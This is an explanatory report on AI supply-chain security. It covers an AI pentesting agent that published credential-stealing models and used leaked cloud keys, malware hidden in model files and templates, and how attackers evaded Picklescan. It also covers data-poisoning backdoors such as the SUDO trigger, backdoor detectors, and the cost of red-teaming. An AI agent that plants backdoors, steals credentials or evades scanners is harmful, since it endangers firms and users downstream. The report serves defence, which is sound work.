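On 24 November JFrog reported that an AI agent had published models designed to steal credentials (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 within ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing. A person gives ARTEX an objective in plain language, and the agent plans the steps, runs the tools and decides what to do with the results. JFrog did not identify the person behind the campaign.

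The first model was presented as a version of Llama, Meta's open model. It contained custom loading code, two malicious pickle files and a template designed to escape its restricted environment. Recent software would have blocked the pickle files and the template by default, but the loading code would still have run for anyone who had allowed it. That code collected passwords and keys from the server and saved them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firm might easily overlook that traffic, because a server that downloads models contacts Hugging Face anyway.

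Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own API key and database password. Those records let JFrog link the campaign to ARTEX. Five hours later, the same account published another model. It contained no weights, and Hugging Face did not flag it as suspicious. By the end of the day, Hugging Face had taken down the account's 13 repositories, and JFrog found no sign that anyone else had lost data.

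The campaign failed, but the account went from a clumsy first attempt to a version that drew no warning in only five hours. Attackers can also use stolen credentials almost at once. In a separate case in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an ARTEX agent searched public code on GitHub, found a company's leaked credential and signed in to the company's Microsoft cloud account. It began copying data from a store of passwords and keys five minutes after starting the search. When some of its requests failed, it corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help.

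Deleting a leaked credential from the code doesn't make it safe. Researchers at GitGuardian, a firm that sells tools for finding such leaks, hid nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave an ARTEX agent access to it. The agent found eight of them in every run in which it investigated, including one that a developer had supposedly deleted in the next change. The organisation whose credential leaked therefore has to cancel it, and doing so the next morning may be many hours too late.

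AI agents under test in 2026 also broke into outside firms, including Hugging Face (Arntz, 2026, *The AI agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face is a warning*), so the attacker in a threat model can be an AI agent.

### Ordinary packages

Most of the code that an AI developer downloads is unrelated to model weights. A package is a bundle of reusable code, and installing one usually installs others that it depends on. Because a package is itself code, an attacker doesn't need a format like pickle to make it run code. Some packages run part of their code during installation, before the developer has used them.

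In 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm, a type of malware that spreads by itself, stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages, which could then infect anyone who installed them. In 2026 a related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, reached the devices of two OpenAI employees. In October 2026 attackers compromised Tensorlake, a package for building AI applications.

A compromised package is harder to avoid than a fake one. A careful developer could have noticed that Open-OSS was not OpenAI, but when attackers take over a genuine package, its name is right and the developer may have used it safely for years.

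The risk grows with the number of packages. Suppose an application depends on 500 packages, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Real compromises are not independent, because one developer may maintain dozens of packages and a worm can spread from one to the next. The risk to the application's owner is lower than the chance of a compromise, because the owner must also install the bad version before anyone withdraws it.

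These are ordinary attacks that would work just as well against a bank. An AI company may lose more, depending on what the infected machine can reach. Keeping weights off employees' laptops, as RAND recommends from SL2 upwards, prevents a worm on a laptop from copying them directly. But the worm may still steal a password or key that gives access to the servers where the weights are stored.

### What each defence proves

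Each of the usual defences establishes something fairly narrow about a download.

| Defence | What it establishes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Safer file format | Loading the weights will not run code | Whether the template and loading code are safe |
| Pinned version and hash | The file is the one the team chose earlier | Whether that file was safe |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed the file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the signer is honest and still controls the key |
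| Scanner | The file contains nothing that the scanner recognises as hostile | Whether it contains something new or well hidden |
| Bill of materials | Which components someone recorded | Whether the list is complete and the components are safe |

**Safer formats.** The Safetensors format stores arrays of numbers and a description of them, with no instructions to run. According to Düzgün, its loader rejects any file that the declared arrays don't fill exactly, so Mir2k could not have added a trojan to the end of a Safetensors file. A Safetensors model still has a chat template, usually in a separate file, and may come with custom loading code. The timdedid attack would therefore work with either format.

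Researchers showed in 2021 that an attacker can also hide malware in a model's weights by changing the last digits of many of the numbers. A safer file format would not prevent this, because the altered weights are still valid numbers. However, the malware does nothing until another program extracts and runs it.

Firms that still need pickle files can load them with PyTorch 2.6 or later, which by default accepts only a limited set of instructions from these files. This is safer than searching for known dangerous functions because it also blocks instructions that nobody has considered.

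**Pinned versions.** Pinning a version means using that exact version until someone decides to change it. Cornelißen also advises recording its hash and giving everyone on the team the same file. A team that had pinned Mir2k's first version would not have received the trigger on 26 November, but would still have had the trojan.

Pinning also helps when attackers compromise a legitimate package, because the team keeps the earlier, safe version. Cline withdrew the unauthorised version of its coding tool after about eight hours, so a firm that waited a few days before installing updates would have avoided it. But the same wait would delay urgent security fixes unless someone reviewed those separately.

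A pinned file can still fetch something new when it runs. The script in the fake Privacy Filter looked up its next command on a public website, so the attackers could change the malware without changing the repository or the script's hash.

**Signatures.** To sign a model, its publisher computes a hash of the files and processes it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed those exact files. A signature proves origin and integrity, but the signed files may still contain malicious code.

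Anyone who required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the fake Privacy Filter, because its makers could copy OpenAI's description but could not sign as OpenAI. Mir2k, however, could have signed both models with a valid key of their own, and the check would have confirmed only that the trojan came from Mir2k. A malicious version also passes the check if an attacker steals a trusted publisher's key or breaks into the system that signs new versions.

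Hugging Face uses Picklescan to check pickle files for functions on a list of dangerous functions. ReversingLabs notes that researchers at another firm, Checkmarx, found functions that could run code but were not on the list.

ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Picklescan had not flagged as dangerous. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains that their creators used an unusual type of compression and deliberately broke the pickle files. Python runs a pickle file's instructions in order, so the malicious instructions ran before Python reached the broken part. Picklescan reported an error at that point but did not warn about the instructions before it. The models had apparently been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved Picklescan.

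Mir2k also took steps to avoid detection. One model had about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, which would defeat a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes. The other contained a compressed copy of the trojan with no recognisable signature of a Windows program. Cornelißen adds that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than two gigabytes, which excludes many language models.

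Düzgün released a free scanner, gguf-radar, that checks templates and hidden data without running the model. It can also rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden data. Cornelißen had not tested it and, because its repository was only two days old, advised people to read its code and run it in isolation. A scanner is also downloaded software, and it may need permission to read every model a firm owns.

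A software bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions. It makes the search much shorter when someone discovers an attack, though it can't prevent one. After Düzgün's report, a firm had to search its laptops, servers and internal stores for the five models, which staff might have renamed. If it had recorded every model's hash, it could have compared those hashes with the published ones in minutes, and would also have found the copy from Ollama.

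The list has to be detailed enough to show what changed. An entry that gives only a model's name would be the same before and after Mir2k altered the template. A useful list would include each model's publisher account, the model it was built from, and hashes of its weights, template and loading code.

Further measures are needed to limit the damage if hostile code runs anyway. A firm can try an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine that holds no real credentials, and require approval before an agent on that machine runs commands. ThreatRoundup also suggests letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. That would have blocked the route the agent's models used to send out stolen passwords, and a server that only runs models rarely needs to upload anything.

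## Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data, without adding any code to the model's files. The backdoor stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could create a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

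### Hidden behaviour from a supplier

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea that a supplier could deliver a model with a backdoor. They showed that a dishonest firm hired to train a model could return one that performed excellently on the customer's test data but misbehaved on inputs the attacker had chosen. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) reproduce one of their examples, in which a yellow square on a stop sign makes the model classify the sign as a speed-limit sign. A customer who tested the model on ordinary photographs of road signs would see nothing wrong.

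Reading the code would not help either. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes tampering with the code that runs a model from tampering with its weights. Hostile code contains instructions that a reviewer or scanner may recognise, whereas a backdoor in the weights changes only the values of the numbers the program uses. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to list everything it will do.

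Testers are also unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If it is six random letters, there are 26⁶, or about 309 million, possibilities. A tester who tried a million of them would have about a 0.3% chance of finding the trigger.

### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

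The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a genuine document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

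They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p₁* + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*)

The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a success. A text has a perplexity of 4 if each of its tokens had a probability of one in four. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

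The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table's last column shows how many documents an attacker would need if the attack required 0.1% of the training text, a share earlier researchers had assumed.

| Weights | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in 0.1% of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
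| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The same pattern appeared in other tests. The researchers taught a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

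### Why a fixed number matters

Because attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the data, developers gain no protection by training on more text. Doubling the training data gives attackers more places to publish poisoned text without increasing the amount they need. The fixed number also means more people could carry out the attack, since one person can write 250 documents but would struggle to publish 155,000.

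Anthropic acknowledges that the result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The largest model in the experiment was much smaller than today's leading systems. The backdoor only produced gibberish, and earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety rules.

The attacker still has to get the documents into the training set. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would reach a training set:

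- 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments
- 71.9% of test comments survived when software extracted the text from the page
- 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this possible with automated commenting. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped pages without comments would need about 6,300 comments on pages that the developer collects. But many sites require an account. The comments also averaged only 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment, and nobody has shown that 250 comments that short would be enough.

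Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into saved copies of pages, not live websites. They also found that poisoned advertisements would fail because their text does not appear in the pages that developers collect. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims.

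### Whether backdoors survive further training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of this further training. They did continue pretraining the Pythia model on clean text, and the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the whole process with a more dangerous backdoor, which was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

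In the largest model, the attack worked on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request, compared with 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it. The attacker had 32 attempts at each prompt, so the rates for a single attempt are lower.

The ordinary-text attack worked on only 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

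This backdoor seems to need many more documents than the gibberish one does. A share of 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare-trigger version worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective trigger with so few documents, so the number it needs is unknown.

Further training sometimes removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one that researchers planted during fine-tuning by poisoning as few as 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%). Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, disabled it. The same kind of training hardly affected the backdoors that Hu and colleagues had planted in pretraining. The stage at which the backdoors were planted may explain the difference, but the experiments also used different models and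 behaviours.

The evidence on model size conflicts too, so a developer can't assume that a larger model will be safer or more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the attack. Graf and colleagues used poisoned text to make models favour one company over another. They found that fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights but less than 15% in one with 709 million.

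### Keeping poison out

| Defence | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Records of data origin | A way to find everything that came from a bad source | Poison from a source nobody suspects |
| Signed data and labels | Proof of who signed them and that nobody has changed them since | Poison that the signer wrote or accepted |
| Filtering | Removal of text that looks unnatural or suspicious | Poison written as ordinary prose |
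| Searching the model for triggers | A chance to find a backdoor without knowing its source | Triggers unlike those the search expects |
| Retraining from a known good copy | A model without the backdoor | Any poison still in the data |

Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the pages. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers could buy an address on such a list and change what appears there. If the dataset's makers had recorded a hash of each page, a developer would notice the change. A digital signature is less useful when the signer accepts text from strangers. For example, a newspaper's valid signature on a web page would also cover a poisoned comment from a reader.

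Labels need their own signatures, as the solar-energy company's case showed. Smith and Ingram cite research in which changing only the labels was enough to plant a backdoor.

Signing the data and labels does not protect the training process. Training software uses random numbers to order the examples and to vary images slightly. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) explains that an attacker who controls those numbers can plant a backdoor through either step. Every signature on the original data would still be valid, so the developer also has to verify the software.

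A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents would stop nearly all of a batch of 250, but if an attacker submitted 25,000, about 250 would get through. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose worked better than poison written as sample conversations. Ordinary prose is also harder for a filter to recognise.

**Retraining.** Developers save copies of a model during training. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through the data, a copy saved a fifth of the way through has been trained on about 50 of them. Restarting from that copy is probably safe, since 100 were not enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. However, the developer must first find and remove the poisoned documents from the remaining data, then pay to repeat the last four-fifths of training. A firm that downloaded the finished model may have no earlier copy.

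### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on memorisation to find backdoor triggers. The scanner first prompts the model to produce text from its training data, which may include poisoned examples, and picks out strings that stand out. It then adds each string to ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt and give an unusually predictable answer. The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

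The scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). But with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

Another method looks for signs of a backdoor in how fine-tuning changed the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this method wrongly flagged two of six clean models when the researchers changed the training settings. After they adjusted for the size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every model with a backdoor. A firm that scans downloaded models will often not know how they were trained, so false alarms of this kind could be common.

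Other detectors monitor the model while it runs. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) gives results for models that handle images and text. Its backdoors came from changes to the models' design rather than from poisoned data, so the results are only a rough guide to detecting backdoors planted through training data.

| Source of the test | What the detector checked | Detected | False alarms |
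|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Whole models | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Whole models | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 after the adjustment |
| *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* | Inputs to an image-search task | 1,386 of 1,500 | 9.93% |
| *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* | Prompts in a refusal task | 500 of 500 | 2.6% |

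A false alarm about a whole model leads to one investigation, but a detector that checks every input can trigger many more. At a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, a service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would get 26,000 false alarms daily.

*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that compares a model's answers with a smaller model's predictions and flags unusual disagreement. In the paper's main tests, the detector missed at most 0.3% of prompts containing the backdoor trigger. Most false alarms came from short answers to ordinary prompts. If the smaller model has learned the same backdoor, the two models agree and the detector may miss the attack.

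Triggers based on meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds when a user seems obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. To test the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, the researchers generated 512 passages from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this type from known harmful behaviour, and succeeded with simple examples but failed in more realistic settings.

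Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other backdoors. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer who uses a model only through an API can't scan it.

### Experiments and deliberate attacks

Researchers have often planted backdoors through poisoned data, but in models they trained or altered themselves. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from publishing poisoned documents to harming a user of the finished model. Hu and colleagues came closer because their backdoor survived all later training, but they added the poisoned data to the dataset directly.

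The deliberate attacks on model repositories that Smith and Ingram cite used malware in model files, not learned backdoors. Malware is easier to confirm because an investigator can extract the code and see what it does. The owner of a model with a learned backdoor may notice nothing until someone uses the trigger, and might then mistake the result for an ordinary error. Reported incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often attackers have tried poisoning.

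Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because developers can't guarantee that their training data is clean. The same check helps when a malicious instruction comes from an email.

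## Calculating whether red-teaming pays

A firm that uses AI cannot afford to test every defence described so far. To decide which tests to buy, it can compare the price of each test with the losses that test is likely to prevent. The arithmetic is easy, but few firms have reliable figures to put into it.

### A break-even rule

Red-teaming pays if

(probability of a successful attack before − probability after) × loss > cost of testing + cost of repairs

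Suppose a successful attack on a company's AI assistant would cost it $4 million, and red-teaming and repairs would reduce the annual chance of one from 5% to 3%. The expected annual loss would fall from $200,000 to $120,000, so the company should pay at most $80,000 a year for this protection. That sum has to cover the testers' fees, the engineers' time and any income lost because the repairs make the assistant less useful.

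Other defences affect how much red-teaming is worth. If the company first limits the assistant's permissions, and this alone lowers the probability to 3.5%, red-teaming that then lowers it to 3% is worth only $20,000.

If skilled testers find nothing, the company may reasonably lower its estimate of the risk from 5% to 3%, but an attacker's chances are the same as before, so the company hasn't gained $80,000. The test is still worth something if it changes what the company does next. Suppose the company plans to spend $100,000 on a defence that it needs only if the assistant has a particular flaw, and it thinks the chance of that is 40%. A $20,000 test that reliably detects the flaw would reduce the expected bill from $100,000 to $20,000 + 40% × $100,000 = $60,000.

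### The Gordon–Loeb limit

The break-even price is the most a firm should pay for a given improvement, but it may do better to buy a smaller one. Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out in 2002 how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. More spending, *z*, lowers the probability of a breach, *S*(*z*), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. With a potential loss of *L*, the firm chooses *z* to minimise

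*z* + *S*(*z*) × *L*

For the types of breach function that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss without the investment. In the example, that is about $73,600. The limit covers all further spending to protect the asset, including access controls and monitoring as well as red-teaming.

A simple case shows where the fraction comes from. Suppose every *k* dollars of spending divides the probability of a breach by *e*, about 2.72. If the expected loss starts at *E*, the best spending is *k* × ln(*E*/*k*). The table applies this formula to the company with an expected loss of $200,000.

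| Cost of dividing the probability by 2.72 | Best spending | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $30,000 | 0.25% |
| $40,000 | $64,400 | 1% |
| $73,600 | $73,600 | 1.8% |
| $120,000 | $61,300 | 3% |
| $200,000 | Nothing | 5% |

A company doesn't need to spend much on protection when it is cheap, or when it is so expensive that little of it is worth buying. Gordon and Loeb concluded that a company should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information, which may cost too much to protect.

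If the company had to pay the full $80,000 to get from 5% to 3%, it would gain nothing overall. In this simple case it would do better to spend about $38,000 and accept a probability of 3.9%.

The 37% is a ceiling rather than a target. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb were professors, summarised their advice as spending only a small fraction of the expected loss. The ceiling also depends on the model's assumptions. *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2006) reports that Jan Willemson challenged the figure in a workshop paper that year. If one of the original conditions is relaxed, the best spending can reach 100% of the expected loss. An all-or-nothing repair can also justify spending more than 37%. For example, the company should buy a $150,000 redesign if it would remove the whole $200,000 expected loss and a cheaper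 one would achieve nothing.

### What a hardened model costs

Testers may report that slightly altered inputs fool a company's model, and the company could respond by training a "robust" model that resists such inputs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most firms should not do this yet. Robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

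They compare the cost of the errors that the two models make. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by hardening, and *p* the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *cₙ* and a successful attack costs *cₐ*. In their equation, every attack fools the ordinary model, while the hardened model is wrong about attacks only as often as it is wrong about anything else. The two models cost the same when

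*cₙ*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *cₐp* = *cₙ*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *cₐp*(1 − *A* + *z*)

Removing the terms that appear on both sides leaves

*cₐp*(*A* − *z*) = *cₙ*(1 − *p*)*z*

so the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is

*z* = *cₐpA* ÷ (*cₙ*(1 − *p*) + *cₐp*)

It is safer to work from the first equation, because one later equation in the paper appears to be missing a *z* and another appears to have a wrong sign.

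If both kinds of error cost the same, the formula reduces to *z* = *pA*. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of its predictions, this gives 1% × 95% = 0.95 percentage points. A hardened model would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the result is (100 × 0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.99 + 1) = 0.477, or about 48 percentage points. A hardened model could be wrong more than half the time and still break even, because attacks cause about 95% of the ordinary model's costs. The table shows how quickly the result changes.

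| Share of predictions that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. If a bank's model wrongly approves a loan, an honest borrower may return the money or a court may recover it, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad.

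The cost of training matters too. Suppose hardening adds $1 million to that cost and lowers accuracy by five percentage points, an ordinary error costs $1, and 1% of predictions are attacks. If each attack costs $100, the hardened model saves about 85 cents per prediction and pays for itself after about 1.2 million predictions. If each attack costs only $1, the hardened model loses 4 cents per prediction and never pays for itself.

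The equations include the cost of hardening a model but not the cost of red-teaming, which does not make the model less accurate. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight reported attacks and found hardening most useful after a data theft, or when customers have the model on their own machines and can take it apart. In other situations, they thought it could be enough to do red-team-style analysis and change the surrounding system, for example by requiring a credit card to sign up and retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working.

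They also recommend checking a random sample of predictions, which would help a firm estimate *p*. If attacks made up 1% of predictions, a sample of 300 would contain at least one attack about 95% of the time. A firm that finds none can be fairly confident that the share is below 1%, provided its checkers can recognise an attack.

### Which attacks are realistic?

Raff and colleagues also rate how much an average company should worry about each type of attack. The ratings come from their own judgement, not from measured frequencies.

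| Attack | Black-box access | Grey-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Recovering training data or copying the model | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means that a firm can use an available defence instead of hardening the model. "Impractical" means that the attacker would need too much information for the attack to be worthwhile.

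There is good evidence that evasion is realistic. Criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face-recognition check and fraudulently obtained $77 million. The best remedy would have been to register people in person and give them cryptographic keys, which has little to do with machine learning.

In realistic tests that Raff and colleagues cite, grey-box evasion succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. The lower rate may offer little protection if attempts are cheap, because three independent attempts at 33% would give a 70% chance of at least one success.

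It makes sense to call white-box attacks impractical when the attacker has to break in to learn about the model, because someone with that much access has easier options. An intruder who wants to change a patient's diagnosis, for example, can edit the medical record instead of subtly altering the scan. This reasoning doesn't apply when a firm builds its product on a published model that anyone can download.

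Copying a model appears to be cheaper than building one. Tramèr and colleagues copied simple models for less than ten cents, and even the large-scale distillation that Anthropic reported probably cost far less than training a leading model. This evidence counts against Raff and colleagues' suggestion that an attacker would find it easier to build a model than to steal one. They also say that a copy can never be better than the original.

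The paper's example of a translation service is not convincing either, because a thief may want only one language pair, such as English and German. Raff and colleagues calculate that a thief would have to repeat the attack over 5,000 times to copy every pair among the service's more than 100 languages.

Some attackers copy a model to evade it rather than to compete with it. In another of the paper's examples, someone built a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter and used it to find messages that would get past the real one. A filter built from scratch would have been much less useful because it would not make the same mistakes as Proofpoint's.

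The argument is stronger as a claim about motive. Few people would copy an average company's model for predicting staff turnover, even if it cost only ten cents. The "solvable" rating is also more convincing for training data than for model theft, because it relies on differential privacy, and Raff and colleagues say only that differential privacy can help slow model theft.

Raff and colleagues put the probability of poisoning at about zero. Incident records give some support to the view that it is rare. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) classified 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36, supply-chain attacks for 7, and the other six categories, including poisoning, for only 9 combined. However, incident counts miss unnoticed backdoors, and Huwyler suspects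 that firms also under-report bias and the gradual decline of models because these are often internal failures.

At least one case of poisoning is well known. Microsoft's Tay chatbot learned from conversations on Twitter, and users taught it to write racist posts. Raff and colleagues describe this as poisoning but leave it out of their case studies because the users did it without automated tools. Leaving it out makes poisoning look rarer than it is.

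They also argue that poisoning is not worth the effort if the attacker has to change a lot of data. The 250-document experiment weakens this argument, though only for a backdoor that produced gibberish. Their main defence against poisoning is to sign each item of data together with its label, but this would not stop an attacker from poisoning a web page before the firm collects it.

The expected loss may not be negligible even when the probability is very low. For example, a 0.1% chance of losing $50 million is an expected loss of $50,000. The paper therefore can't show that the expected loss is about zero by multiplying a probability of about zero by a "large" cost.

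Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other valuable targets, and for companies whose models become part of other firms' products. Many sellers of language models belong to the last group. The researchers also expect their advice to change, because better ordinary security will eventually make the model the easiest thing to attack.

### When a firm should spend nothing

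Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, asks how a firm should decide both how widely to use AI and how much to spend on defending it. The expected loss from AI-related breaches is

(*α* ÷ (*α* + *d*)) × *λαθ*

In this formula, *α* measures how widely the firm uses AI, *d* its defence, *θ* the AI's capability and *λ* how damaging a breach would be. The fraction is the probability of a breach. The first unit of defence costs 1 and reduces the expected loss at a rate of *λθ*. If *λθ* is 1 or less, even that unit is not worth buying, so the firm spends nothing on defence specific to AI. Above that threshold, the best amount is

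*d* = *α*(√(*λθ*) − 1)

Choi sets *λ* by dividing each industry's average breach cost by the global average of $4.88 million, which gives 0.71 for retail and 2 for healthcare. At a capability of 1, a retailer is below the threshold and buys no dedicated defence, while a hospital buys 0.41 units for each unit of AI. If capability doubles, the retailer buys 0.19 units per unit of AI and the hospital buys 1.

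The figures are illustrative, the threshold depends on how Choi scales productivity and losses, and the model assumes that the firm already pays for ordinary security. The result therefore does not show that a real retailer can skip testing.

Choi assumes that capability raises the loss because firms with weak controls give more capable systems wider access to data and more freedom to act. A firm that upgrades its model without widening the model's access can avoid the extra loss, and may need less additional defence. With weak controls, a better model can be a reason to use AI less. In Choi's healthcare example, the best level of use falls from 1.5 to 1 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, and then starts to rise again.

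### Deterring attackers or minimising costs

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, add an attacker who observes the firm's defences and then decides how hard to search for a flaw. The firm can pay to discover its own flaws faster, through automated tests and human red-teaming, or to recover faster after a break-in. If *m* is the rate of discovery and *μ* the rate of repair, the attacker gives up when

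*m* × *μ* ≥ *vr* ÷ *c*

where *v* is the attacker's gain for each unit of time that a flaw remains usable, *r* is how productive the search is and *c* is what it costs. A firm can reach this point by improving either rate, because quick repairs leave the attacker less time to profit.

However, deterring the attacker may cost more than it is worth. The table applies the formulas to one of Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative settings, in arbitrary units of money.

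| Choice | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total cost | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing more | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 50% |
| Minimise the total cost | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 | 33% |
| Deter the attacker as cheaply as possible | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 | 0% |

Deterrence is better than doing nothing, but the firm does best by accepting a one-in-three chance of a break-in. About nine-tenths of its extra spending then goes on faster repair rather than finding more flaws. If each unit of time under attack cost the firm 12 instead of 8, deterrence would become the best choice. Majumdar and Chavan did not fit these numbers to real attacks, so their example shows that the two goals can differ but not how often they do.

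### Unknown probabilities and very large losses

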